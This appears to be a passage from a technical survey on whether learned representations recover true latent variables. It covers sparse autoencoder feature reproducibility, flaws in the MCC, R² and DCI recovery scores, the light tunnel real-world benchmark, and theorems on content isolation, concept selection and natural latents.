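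With so many directions, the same activations can have several codes. In a plane, let diamond have the direction (1, 0), lamplight (0, 1) and glitter (1, 1)/√2. The activation vector (1, 1) is one unit of diamond plus one unit of lamplight, or 1.41 units of glitter. The penalty is 2λ for the first code and 1.41λ for the second, so the glitter code has the lower training loss.

Researchers in compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from few measurements, found conditions that exclude such ambiguity. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, build on the restricted isometry property. It requires that

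(1 − δ)‖s‖² ≤ ‖Ds‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖s‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code s, where D is the matrix with the dictionary's directions as columns. In other words, any small group of directions must be nearly perpendicular. If two codes with at most k active features each give the same activations, their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and D maps it to zero. If the property holds for all such vectors with δ below 1, the difference must be zero, so the codes are equal. The three directions in the plane violate it when k is 2, because diamond plus lamplight minus 1.41 units of glitter is zero.

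When the dictionary is also unknown, the data must contain enough different combinations of features. If two features always occur together, no method can distinguish their directions from any other pair in the same plane. Even a known dictionary is not always enough to determine which features are active. Nelson and colleagues construct one for which every continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs.

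The sparsity penalty can also split features that a network uses. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that at an optimum of the standard objective, no feature is active only when another is. But many concepts occur only alongside another. Suppose a network has one direction for diamond and another for jewellery set with diamonds. An optimal dictionary would not keep both, but could instead have one feature for diamond jewellery and one for all other diamonds. A program that maximized the second feature would not count diamonds set in rings.

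### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different features. Nelson and colleagues measured the effect on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using TopK autoencoders with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time. When they paired the features of two dictionaries as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity between paired directions was 0.81. The codes agreed less, since the two autoencoders shared only about 23 of their 40 active features on a given input, or 40 per cent of the features active in at least one of them.

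The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and also compared two published ones for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features. They added single features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it got worse, the feature duplicated information already there. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. In the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 features were unlike any in the smallest.

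The larger dictionaries had a different problem, because many of their features were combinations. A small dictionary might describe a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square", while a large one can use a single "blue square" feature. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, fame and Germany, among others. These decompositions explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. However, a language model given descriptions of a feature's parts correctly identified the feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is likely to give a unique, complete list of indivisible features.

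More training data might be expected to help. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same best match in the reference, with cosines above 0.7. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

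| Training tokens | Recovered, BatchTopK autoencoder | Recovered, ReLU autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The ReLU version uses a sparsity penalty, while BatchTopK keeps only the largest activations in each training batch. Reconstruction with 5 million tokens was already close to the reference's, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found reproducible features.

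Ghosh and colleagues compare each autoencoder with one larger run, so their study does not show whether more data would make different seeds agree. In two of the three matched pairs they print, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. If they did, runs with different seeds might agree less. Their theorem guarantees that the features converge as data increases only if the features are identifiable and training finds the optimum.

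A cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees, is also a lenient standard for the diamond problem, because glitter has a cosine of 0.71 with diamond and would count as a match. A match at this threshold is still very unlikely to arise by chance, since random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the unstable features carry little information and cluster in subspaces that recur from seed to seed. Some of the differences between the autoencoders may therefore arise because they learn different directions within the same subspaces.

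### Making the features reproducible

Nelson and colleagues changed the standard TopK autoencoder in three ways to bring it closer to the classical conditions. They allowed features to be negative, so a dictionary no longer needs separate features for opposite directions. They added a penalty that encourages the restricted isometry property, checking it only for groups of features likely to interact, because checking every group would be impossible. They also replaced the nearly linear encoder with one that refines its code in five steps. They prove that if two autoencoders reconstruct the data well, satisfy this weaker form of the property, and are trained on data with sufficiently varied combinations of features, their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same, up to order and sign. The remaining difference disappears as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

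The table shows the share of active features that two runs had in common. Each row adds one change to the row above. The artificial data came from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions.

| Version | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error on Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
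| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

On artificial data, the full method made the runs agree almost perfectly. On the language model, it gave the best reconstruction but slightly less agreement than the ordinary TopK autoencoder. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. Another possibility is that the language model's activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions, whereas the artificial data were constructed that way.

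In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that activations are sums of feature directions, and they call the true features atoms. If every combination of K atoms occurs with enough variety, and the atoms' directions satisfy a version of the isometry property, then no other suitable dictionary describes the activations exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer directions would sometimes need at least twice as many active features.

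Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than the full set of atoms, and a second theorem covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A well-trained dictionary of size m approximately recovers every atom with pᵢ ≥ C·T(m), for some constant C. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee covers rarer atoms. If diamond is a rare topic in the training text, only a very large dictionary would be guaranteed to contain it. The guarantee also excludes pairs of atoms that nearly always occur together.

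The theory predicts that common features persist as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match, again with a cosine of at least 0.7, in each of five larger dictionaries. When they trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of the directions matched. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, at most 15 per cent matched.

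These results can be reconciled with those of Leask and colleagues, because a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's features and still add new ones and combinations. Peng and colleagues also found that a feature for words beginning with "a" weakened as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries more active features. That makes sense, because a general feature and a specific one take up two of the allowed active features, while a combined feature takes up only one. However, about 30 per cent of the directions did not persist. Both models also produce embeddings of finished texts, so the result may not apply to the inner layers of a language model.

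### Do models converge on one picture of reality?

Huh and colleagues (2024) propose a much broader kind of agreement. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, interpreting one network would help us interpret the others, and a powerful AI system would be less likely to have concepts that we can't translate.

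Separately trained networks agreed more closely when they were larger or trained on more data in the experiments of Roeder and colleagues, and when they were wider in those of Nielsen and colleagues. Many vision networks also form similar detectors for edges and curves.

Shared training data would explain most of this equally well. In the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, two models agree because both match the same distribution of text, and they would agree just as closely if the text were false. Edge detectors are an efficient way to encode almost any photograph, so finding them in many networks is weak evidence that networks also share concepts such as "diamond". Researchers are also more likely to notice and report features that match than those that don't.

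A better test would compare networks trained on different data. Peng and colleagues come close with their comparison across text collections, but they change only the data for the sparse autoencoders and use the same embedding model throughout. Agreement between networks for images and networks for text is stronger evidence, but photographs and captions are both records that people made of scenes they found interesting. Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that the differences will disappear as training data include satellite images, medical scans, protein structures and everything else we can measure. Even then, people would have chosen the instruments and what to measure with them. Physics also uses different concepts at different scales, and these do not always combine into a single description, so more data need not lead to a single set of concepts.

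The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the claim, that networks trained on similar records of the human world come to share much of their structure. This could make a method for finding the representation of diamond in one network useful in another. Under some conditions, a single variable can also be translated between models that differ in other respects, which is the purpose of natural latents. But agreement between networks, like agreement between separate training runs of one network, would not show that the shared variable is the right one.

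## How recovery is measured, and a test on a real system

Researchers can directly check whether a method has recovered the latents only when they know the true values, so most tests use simulated data and summarize the comparison in a single score. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine on R², and two on DCI. The three scores measure different things, and each can be high even when latents are still mixed or missing.

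### Computing the three scores

The MCC averages the absolute correlations between the latents and their best-matched learned coordinates. With Pearson correlation, the score is 1 only if the latents are recovered up to order, sign and units. With Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks, any element-wise recovery gives a score of 1.

The linear-probe R² measures how well a linear regression on the learned representation predicts the true latents for new observations. For each latent, it is 1 minus the ratio of the regression's mean squared error to the latent's variance, and the score is the average over all latents. Every invertible linear mixture of the latents scores 1, so the score is suited to testing linear identifiability but cannot show whether the representation separates the latents.

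DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The disentanglement score takes five steps:

1. Train a probe, which may be nonlinear, to predict each of the d latents from all the coordinates.
2. Record how important each coordinate is for predicting each latent, for example by the size of its weight in a linear probe.
3. Divide each coordinate's importances by their total to get shares p₁, …, p_d.
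4. Give the coordinate a score of 1 − H/log d, where H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ is the entropy of the shares. The score is 1 if one latent has the whole share and 0 if all latents have equal shares.
5. Average these scores, weighting each coordinate by its part of the total importance.

The DCI score assumes that each coordinate helps predict only one latent, though several coordinates may help predict the same one. With two latents, a coordinate whose predictive importance is split 90 to 10 per cent between them scores only 0.53.

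The table applies the scores to three representations of the room, with unlimited data and with diamond and lighting as independent standard Gaussians.

| Representation | MCC (Pearson) | MCC (Spearman) | Linear-probe R² | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−z₂, z₁³), element-wise recovery | 0.89 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Glitter and contrast | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| (z₁, random noise) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

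The first representation meets the standard of an element-wise theorem, but it does worse on two of the scores because its scale is distorted. The second has a perfect R², although neither of its coordinates is the amount of diamond. The third has a perfect DCI score, although it contains no information about the lighting.

### Encoders built by hand

A trained network may score low because of its training or because of the metric. Joshi and colleagues ruled out the first cause by using formulas to compute representations from known latents, so they knew exactly how each representation related to the latents. They wanted a score that ignores correlations among the latents, falls only when information is lost, stays the same when a representation has extra coordinates, and is near zero for random representations. None of the six metrics they rated meets all four requirements.

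Correlated latents inflate the MCC. Consider a representation of the room that is always mixed in the same way, h₁ = z₁ + ½z₂ and h₂ = ½z₁ + z₂. If diamond and lighting have a correlation of ρ, then by a formula that Joshi and colleagues derive, the MCC is

(1 + ρ/2) / √(1.25 + ρ).

The correlation between h₁ and diamond is 0.89 for independent latents, 0.96 for the jeweller's room, where ρ = 0.6, and 0.99 for ρ = 0.9, although in all three cases one unit of lamplight raises h₁ half as much as one unit of diamond does. In the experiments, the MCC of entangled encoders reached 0.97. The DCI score had the opposite problem. It fell to nearly zero for even moderate mixing, so a linear mixture that preserved all the information scored about the same as a useless code.

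R² was unaffected by the correlations, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated latents. But *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that R² can mislead when researchers use it to check what a single coordinate contains. In the jeweller's room, a coordinate that perfectly captures the diamonds has an R² of 0.36 for the lighting, because jewellers with more diamonds buy brighter lamps.

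Yao and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulation with three causally related latents. A well-trained encoder recovered the first latent almost perfectly (R² = 0.998), but its output also predicted the other two, with R² values of 0.75 and 0.80. When they mixed the other two latents into this output, those values fell to 0.54 and 0.66, so the corrupted representation looks purer than the original by this measure.

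Their alternative, T-MEX, tests whether a coordinate still depends on a latent once all the other latents are known. In a set of rooms with equal amounts of diamond, glitter still varies with the lighting, while a true diamond coordinate does not. T-MEX counts how many of these tests disagree with the pattern a theorem predicts. The count averaged 0.12 for the good encoder, close to the 0.1 expected from false alarms alone, and 2 for the corrupted one. T-MEX also falls short by the standards of Joshi and colleagues, partly meeting two of their four requirements and failing the other two.

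### Lost latents and random codes

The DCI score can stay high when an encoder loses a latent, because a latent that no coordinate predicts has zero importance and so gets no weight in the average. Joshi and colleagues prove that if an encoder keeps some independent latents perfectly and discards the rest, the score approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. They give conflicting accounts of the matching experiment, reporting in one place that the score was still perfect after nine of ten latents were lost and in another that it declined steadily. If it did decline, a possible reason is that some probes rescale their importances to add up to one, even for a latent they cannot predict.

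The MCC stayed at 1 in this experiment, even with only one latent left, because it averages only over the pairs that can be matched. R² fell roughly in proportion to the number of latents kept, as expected for independent latents.

Random codes can also get a high MCC when there are few samples. If a code is unrelated to the latents, its correlation with each of them in n samples is typically about 1/√n. Pairing each latent with its best match among m coordinates raises the expected score to roughly √(2 log m / n). With half as many coordinates as samples, the measured MCC of pure noise was 0.83, compared with 0.48 from the formula. R² stayed near zero because the probe was tested on new observations.

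Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting the MCC when there are fewer than ten samples per coordinate. That rule may be too strict for large representations, because their formula depends on the logarithm of m. For 4,096 coordinates, it gives about 0.2 with 400 samples and 0.02 with 40,960. They also recommend computing the same score for a random encoder of the same size, with the same number of samples, and reporting both scores, which removes the need for a sample-size rule.

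Having more coordinates than latents causes further errors. Suppose a representation stores the camera's angle as a sine and a cosine. Together they determine the angle, but the MCC can pair the angle with only one of them. In the experiments, the MCC of such codes fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per latent to 0.65 with ten, although the codes lost no information. The DCI score of linearly entangled codes rose from 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates per latent grew from 1.5 to ten. Sparse autoencoders have far more coordinates than the activations they describe, so both errors are relevant to them.

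### Several correct lists of latents

All these scores require a list of the true latents, and sometimes several lists are equally good. In the electrical circuit of Joshi and colleagues, only two of the four quantities can vary freely, because a resistor's temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V obey two laws:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR,

where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes how quickly it rises with temperature.

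Suppose the resistance is 100 ohms at 20 °C and α is 0.004 per degree. At 70 °C it is 120 ohms, so a current of 0.1 amperes requires 12 volts. Someone who knows only the temperature and the current can therefore work out the other two quantities. Someone who knows the voltage and the current can divide them to get 120 ohms, and then infer 70 °C. Of the six possible pairs, only temperature and resistance is never enough, because it reveals nothing about the current. (Voltage and current fail only when no current flows.)

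An encoder that outputs temperature and current has therefore lost nothing, while one that outputs temperature and resistance has lost the current. If the benchmark lists all four quantities as true latents, both encoders have an MCC of 1, because each output matches an item on the list. A probe can do better, since it easily predicts resistance from temperature, which determines it. But voltage depends jointly on two quantities, and the nonlinear probe failed to detect this kind of dependence in the experiments that included it. The scores based on the probe then penalized the lossless encoder as if it had dropped an independent latent. For R², this is a practical limit rather than a fundamental one, because a flexible enough probe with enough data could learn to multiply current by resistance.

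Even an encoder that outputs all four quantities perfectly can have a DCI score below 1. A nonlinear probe can predict the temperature from either the temperature coordinate or the resistance coordinate, and if it uses both, the resistance coordinate appears to mix the two quantities.

The scores also depend on which variables the benchmark lists. If it listed only temperature and current, an encoder with no voltage coordinate would get a perfect score, even if the user needed the voltage.

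### The light tunnel

Another weakness of simulated tests is that researchers often generate the data to fit their own method's assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a physical apparatus whose true latents they could set and record.

The light tunnel is a long chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Between them, two rotating frames each hold a polarizer, a filter that passes light vibrating in one direction. Sensors measure the lamp's electrical current, the polarizer angles, and the light at three positions. A computer controls five inputs, which serve as the latents: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the two polarizer angles, θ₁ and θ₂.

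The image is approximately linear in the three brightness settings, except where the camera is overexposed. The light that gets through both polarizers is proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), plus a small constant because the polarizers never block it completely. The brightness of the image depends on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the frames form a halo that shows each angle separately. Different inputs therefore give different images, as most theorems require.

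To confirm that the images contain enough information to recover the five inputs, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on labeled images to predict them. On new images, its R² was 0.976 for the data used with two of the methods and 0.914 for the data used with the third.

The study also includes a simulated version of the experiment, with formulas for the sensors and a small neural network that generates an image from the five inputs. If a method works on the simulated data and fails on the real data, the cause must be a difference between the two.

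The computer draws the inputs from a causal model that the experimenters chose. The tunnel therefore tests assumptions about how latents produce observations, but not whether such causal models describe the real world.

### Three methods in the tunnel

Gamella and colleagues chose one method from each of three families. All three had worked on synthetic data in their original papers, and the team reproduced settings from those papers before testing the methods on the tunnel.

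The contrastive method, by Buchholz and others, learns from ordinary data and interventions on single latents. It assumes a linear Gaussian causal model, and the experimenters used such a model to generate the inputs. They collected 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 more for each of five interventions, each shifting the average of one input.

The multiview method, which Yao, Xu and others published in 2024, takes different measurements of the same scene and should recover, as a block, the latents that the measurements share. The camera image depends on all five inputs. The current and the first two light sensors depend only on the three colours, and each angle sensor depends on one polarizer.

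The temporal method, CITRIS, learns from a sequence of observations in which the inputs influence one another over time. In most steps, the computer resets one input at random and passes the identity of that input to the method. The sequence had 100,000 steps.

The table gives averages over five training runs for the contrastive and temporal methods.

| Method and score | Ideal | Real data | Simulated data |
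|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive, errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, R² for each input from its own coordinates | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for an input from another input's coordinates | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on simulated images, with an MCC of 0.891, but failed on real ones, where its five runs also produced very different causal graphs. A search over 54 combinations of training settings did not raise its average score on the real data above 0.36. The inputs were correlated, which can inflate the MCC, so 0.891 may overstate the recovery on simulated images.

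The multiview method partly succeeded. From the image and the light sensors, it recovered the red, green and blue settings with R² values of about 0.81, 0.70 and 0.88. The second angle, which these two views do not share, had an R² of about 0.6. Because the inputs were correlated, that score is not by itself evidence of a mistake. But when the method had to find the one angle that the image shared with an angle sensor, its R² was only about 0.4. The sensor encoder learned the angle, but the image encoder did not. The same image encoder reached 0.993 when the researchers trained it with labels, so the network could read the angles. Results on simulated data were similar.

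CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, and Gamella and colleagues could not determine why. The original paper used the true latents to choose among trained models, but they had left out this step because a real user would not have the true latents.

### What explains the failures?

Gamella and colleagues attribute the contrastive method's failure to measurement noise. The lamp controls its brightness by switching on and off 2,000 times a second, and this flicker interacts with the camera in complicated ways. The camera also adds noise of its own. The strength of the noise depends on the polarizer angles, so it is not just a random amount added to a fixed image. The method assumes that the latents determine the image exactly. It also has to detect small changes in the latents' distribution, and noise may make this too hard.

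The comparison supports this explanation but does not isolate the effect of noise, because the network that generates the simulated images also smooths out the fine reflection details that reveal the separate angles. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would show whether noise alone is enough to make the method fail. Noise is unlikely to be the main reason the other two methods failed, since they did about equally badly without it. Their training may have got stuck, or they may have needed other architectures or more data.

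Gamella and colleagues argue that only a failure in the tunnel is informative, because success would not guarantee success on more complex systems, while a method that fails on such a simple one can be expected to fail elsewhere. The inference from failure needs some caution. The tunnel is simple to describe, but the separate angles are visible only through a faint halo, and a method that misses them might still recover latents with more visible effects. The results also cover only one method from each family. Still, they are strong evidence against assuming that an implementation will work on real data just because a theorem covers an idealized version of the problem.

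### Later benchmarks

*CIDER-FM* (2026) reuses the tunnel data for an easier task, predicting a light sensor's reading from the colour settings while the polarizer angles stay hidden. The model receives the settings as numbers, so the task does not test whether it can recover latents from images.

Yao and colleagues tested T-MEX on another real system, videos of ants in a randomized experiment on whether exposure to a chemical changes their grooming. Among models that classified grooming with over 80 per cent accuracy, those that passed the T-MEX tests gave less biased estimates of the effect. This is evidence that the score is useful in practice, but the models were not fully unsupervised, because they learned to recognize grooming from human labels.

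The newer evidence on recovery without labels comes from simulations. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built *CausalVerse*, a collection of realistic rendered images and videos with known latents. On three kinds of image, such as a cylinder compressing a spring, a network trained with labels had an average MCC of 0.99, while the best method without labels reached 0.58. A contrastive method had an R² of 0.97 but an MCC of only 0.43, so its representation contained most of the information about the latents but did not separate them. The theory behind that method guarantees only the recovery of a block of latents, so the low MCC does not contradict it. On videos, five methods had MCCs between 0.17 and 0.25.

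Violated assumptions explain part of this gap. The method with the best MCC requires 2n + 1 contexts for n changing latents, and the data had only four. When Chen and colleagues generated enough contexts for one scene, the MCC on that scene clearly improved. Wrong context labels reduced performance more than having too few contexts did.

In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) respond to the gap between theory and practice by trying to recover only the group of latents that the available interventions change, without separating the latents within it. They tested their method on images of a simulated robot. The observations depended on one another over time and the number of latents was uncertain, both of which violate their theorem's assumptions, but the representation still retained significant information about the robot's pose.

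## Guarantees for one variable instead of all

A diamond maximizer needs only one latent variable, but most of the theorems so far recover all of them, so they require assumptions about everything in the scene, including lamps, chairs and camera angles. Causal abstractions relax these assumptions by merging latents into groups. We can also recover only the variable we want, or a small block that contains it, and allow any amount of mixing in the rest of the representation.

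### What two views have in common

Suppose we photograph each room twice and change the lamps, the furniture and the camera angle in between, but never the diamonds. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* uses "content", c, for the latents that always stay the same and "style", s, for those that may change. The two views are x = g(c, s) and x̃ = g(c, s̃). In practice, researchers usually make the second view by altering the first image, for example by cropping it or distorting its colours.

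Content and style can be dependent, for example if jewellers with more diamonds buy brighter lamps. The theorem requires a smooth, invertible mixing function and a latent density that is positive almost everywhere. Each style latent must also have some chance of changing, alone or together with others, and every sufficiently small change must be possible.

The encoder f has one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each content latent, so we have to know how many there are. Training minimizes

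E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − H(f(x)),

where H is the entropy. Contrastive training approximates this objective. With infinite data, every smooth encoder that reaches the minimum outputs an invertible function of the content, so the content is identifiable as a block.

The proof applies the Darmois construction to the true content, which gives independent uniform coordinates that do not depend on the style. These coordinates are the same for both views, and no distribution between 0 and 1 has a higher entropy than the uniform one, so they minimize both terms. Any other optimal encoder must therefore also give both views the same output and produce a uniform distribution. If its output depended on the lighting, a small change to the lamp would alter the output in some region of rooms. Such changes have a positive probability, so some pairs of views would get different outputs. The output therefore depends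 only on the content, and the uniform distribution ensures that the function from content to output is invertible.

If the amount of diamond is the only content latent, the encoder has one coordinate, which must be the percentile rank of that amount or the rank reversed. But if the display case also stays the same in every pair, the content block contains both the case and the diamonds.

In a simulation with five content and five style latents, a nonlinear regression on the representation predicted content with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00. The R² for style was 0.07 when all the latents were independent and 0.80 when style depended on content. The 0.80 does not necessarily mean that the representation contained style, because content then helps to predict style. However, the R² for style was also 0.37 when content latents depended only on each other and style latents only on each other. It would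 have been zero if the representation had isolated content perfectly, so the representation still contained some style information.

A second experiment used rendered images of seven kinds of object under a coloured spotlight. The table shows how well the representation predicted two of the latents. Guessing the kind of object at random would score about 0.14.

| How the two views differed | Kind of object | Background colour |
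|---|---|---|
| Large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Cropping is meant to preserve both the kind of object and the background colour, but the encoder kept the colour and largely lost the object, perhaps in part because a crop can cut off the object. The encoder represented the object well only when colour distortion made the background colour useless for matching views. When the researchers changed the colour latents directly and rendered a new image, instead of distorting the finished one, the score for the kind of object rose from 0.42 to 1.00. So even if the theorem is right about the latents, it can be hard to find an image edit that leaves a particular latent unchanged.

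### Selecting observations for a concept

People often sort photographs by what they show. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* that such collections can be enough to identify the concept used to select them. They define a simple concept as a weighted sum t of the latents. For the amount of diamond, t = z₁.

To build a collection, someone makes a noisy estimate of t for each photograph and keeps those whose estimate equals a target b. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the density of the latents in the collection is proportional to

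p(z) · exp(−(t − b)²/(2σ²)),

where p(z) is their density in the unselected photographs and can have any shape.

We can see why this works by comparing two collections with targets b₁ and b₂. When we divide the density of a photograph in one by its density in the other, p(z) and the stretching factor of the mixing function cancel. So do the terms in t², which leaves

log [p₁(x)/p₂(x)] = (b₁ − b₂)t/σ² + constant.

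If σ = 1, the targets are 1 and −1, and the distribution of diamond is symmetric about zero, then the constant is zero and the log-ratio is 2t. A photograph that is 7.4 times as common in the first collection as in the second shows a room with t = 1. Any other model of this kind that fits both collections must give the same ratios, so its concept can differ from t only in scale and zero point.

Unlike element-wise recovery, this guarantee rules out the distorted scales that can cause errors when a program maximizes an average. Knowing which collection has more diamonds determines the sign. The guarantee also holds if the lamps are brighter in rooms with more diamonds, because the relation between brightness and diamonds is the same in both collections and cancels.

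To identify n concepts, the theorem requires the unselected photographs and n + 1 collections, or n + 2 data sets in total. A collection can be selected for several concepts, and the learner does not need to know which. The concepts must be linearly independent, the collections must differ enough, and for any two concepts, some collection must be selected for the first but not the second. The concepts are then identifiable up to their order and the scale and zero point of each. Identifying five concepts in a scene with a thousand latents requires seven data sets, compared with 2,001 to identify all the latents under the variability condition.

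The result depends heavily on how people select the photographs. If they judge the amount of diamond partly by how much the room sparkles, they select the collections for a mixture of diamond and lighting, and the theorem identifies that mixture. The derivation also requires the noise to be Gaussian and equally large for every target.

Rajendran and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with two to four concepts and three to eight latents. The R² was between 0.94 and 0.99, and the mean correlation coefficient between 0.86 and 0.98. They also used their framework to steer the language model LLaMA towards truthful answers. A known method does this by adding the average difference between the model's representations of true and false answers. They changed it to give more weight to examples that resembled the current question. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test was 29.5 per cent, compared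 with 28.8 for the best earlier version and 25.7 without steering. This experiment assumes that the model already represents truthfulness linearly, so it does not test whether the concept can be recovered.

### Latents that matter for a task

We can also use a task to pick out the variable we want. Suppose an appraiser values the contents of each room, and only the diamonds affect the valuation. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, show how to separate the latents that matter for a task from the rest, using a sequence of observations and the recorded outcomes of one or more tasks, such as the valuations.

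Their first theorem shows how to identify which periods of the sequence contribute to which task. Two periods contribute to the same task exactly when their latents are dependent given the task's outcome and the latents at the neighbouring time steps. For example, morning and afternoon traffic may be unrelated, but if we know that a delivery arrived on time despite a slow morning, we can infer that the afternoon was fast.

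The second theorem concerns the latents at a single time step. Let u(z) be the outcome of the task as a function of the latents. A latent is relevant if changing it can change u. Under the theorem's conditions, a model that merely fits the data has at least as many relevant latents as the true model, and may mix irrelevant ones into them. If it has the same number, its relevant latents are an invertible function of the true relevant ones. The theorem allows any smooth invertible mixing function and requires no interventions. If diamond is the only relevant latent, such a model represents it in a separate coordinate, on an unknown scale, but if gold also affects the valuation, the two may stay mixed.

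When several latents are relevant, the theorem rules out a serious difficulty by assumption. Suppose the valuation is the number of carats times the price per carat, and a photograph reveals both. A rival model can use the valuation as one latent and the price per carat as the other. This model fits the data with one relevant latent instead of two, so a penalty on the number of relevant latents would favour it, even though that latent mixes the two true ones. The theorem excludes this model by restricting which derivatives can be zero. That restriction involves the learned model as well as the true one, so we cannot check it by studying the world alone.

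In simulations where a fifth of the latents were relevant, the learned relevant part predicted the true relevant latents well and the others poorly. The researchers also tried the method on generated pictures of cats, where the tasks were wearing glasses, a hat or a tie. With a sparsity penalty, changing the latents for a task mostly changed the accessory, while without the penalty it also changed features such as colour. They judged this by eye because nobody knows the pictures' true latents. They give no guarantees for finite samples.

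### Natural latents

In all three approaches, somebody has to provide the link to diamond, by keeping diamond fixed, selecting for it or recording a task that depends on it. The theorems also assume that the data come from true latents, including the wanted variable. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) assume no true latents. They compare two models of the same data, Alice's and Bob's, and ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

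The data have at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two separate regions of a gas. The two models assign exactly the same probability to every possible outcome in these parts, but their latents may be completely different.

A latent M mediates between the parts if they are independent once we know M. A latent R is redundant if we can compute it from either part alone, so that R = r₁(X₁) = r₂(X₂) for some functions r₁ and r₂. A natural latent has both properties.

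The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium in a fixed container. The temperature is redundant because each region contains enough molecules for us to estimate it very precisely from that region alone. It also mediates, because once we know it, observing the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about the motion in a distant one. Both properties hold only approximately, but the errors are tiny.

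### Why every mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem is that if M mediates and R is redundant, then R is a function of M. The exact version has a short proof. Given M, the parts X₁ and X₂ are independent, so r₁(X₁) and r₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal R, so R is independent of itself given M, which is possible only if it is constant. So each value of M allows only one value of R.

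For example, suppose that, given M, the gas was equally likely to be hot or cold. Since the two regions would be independent given M, one would look hot and the other cold half of the time. That contradicts the assumption that we can read the same R from both.

A natural latent is therefore a function of every mediator, and every redundant latent is a function of it. If two latents are both natural for the same parts, each is a function of the other, so a natural latent is unique up to an invertible function.

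### Translation into every rival model

Now suppose Alice's latent is the temperature and Bob's is any latent that mediates, such as the temperature in other units or a complete description of every molecule in the first region. By the theorem, the temperature is a function of Bob's latent.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that among mediators only natural latents have this guarantee. Suppose Alice's latent mediates and is a function of every latent that Bob could choose. Bob could choose X₁ itself, which mediates because X₁ is constant once we know it, and so independent of X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Her latent is therefore redundant, and because it also mediates, it is natural.

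The assumption that Alice's latent mediates is necessary because she could otherwise choose a constant, which is a function of any variable but contains no information.

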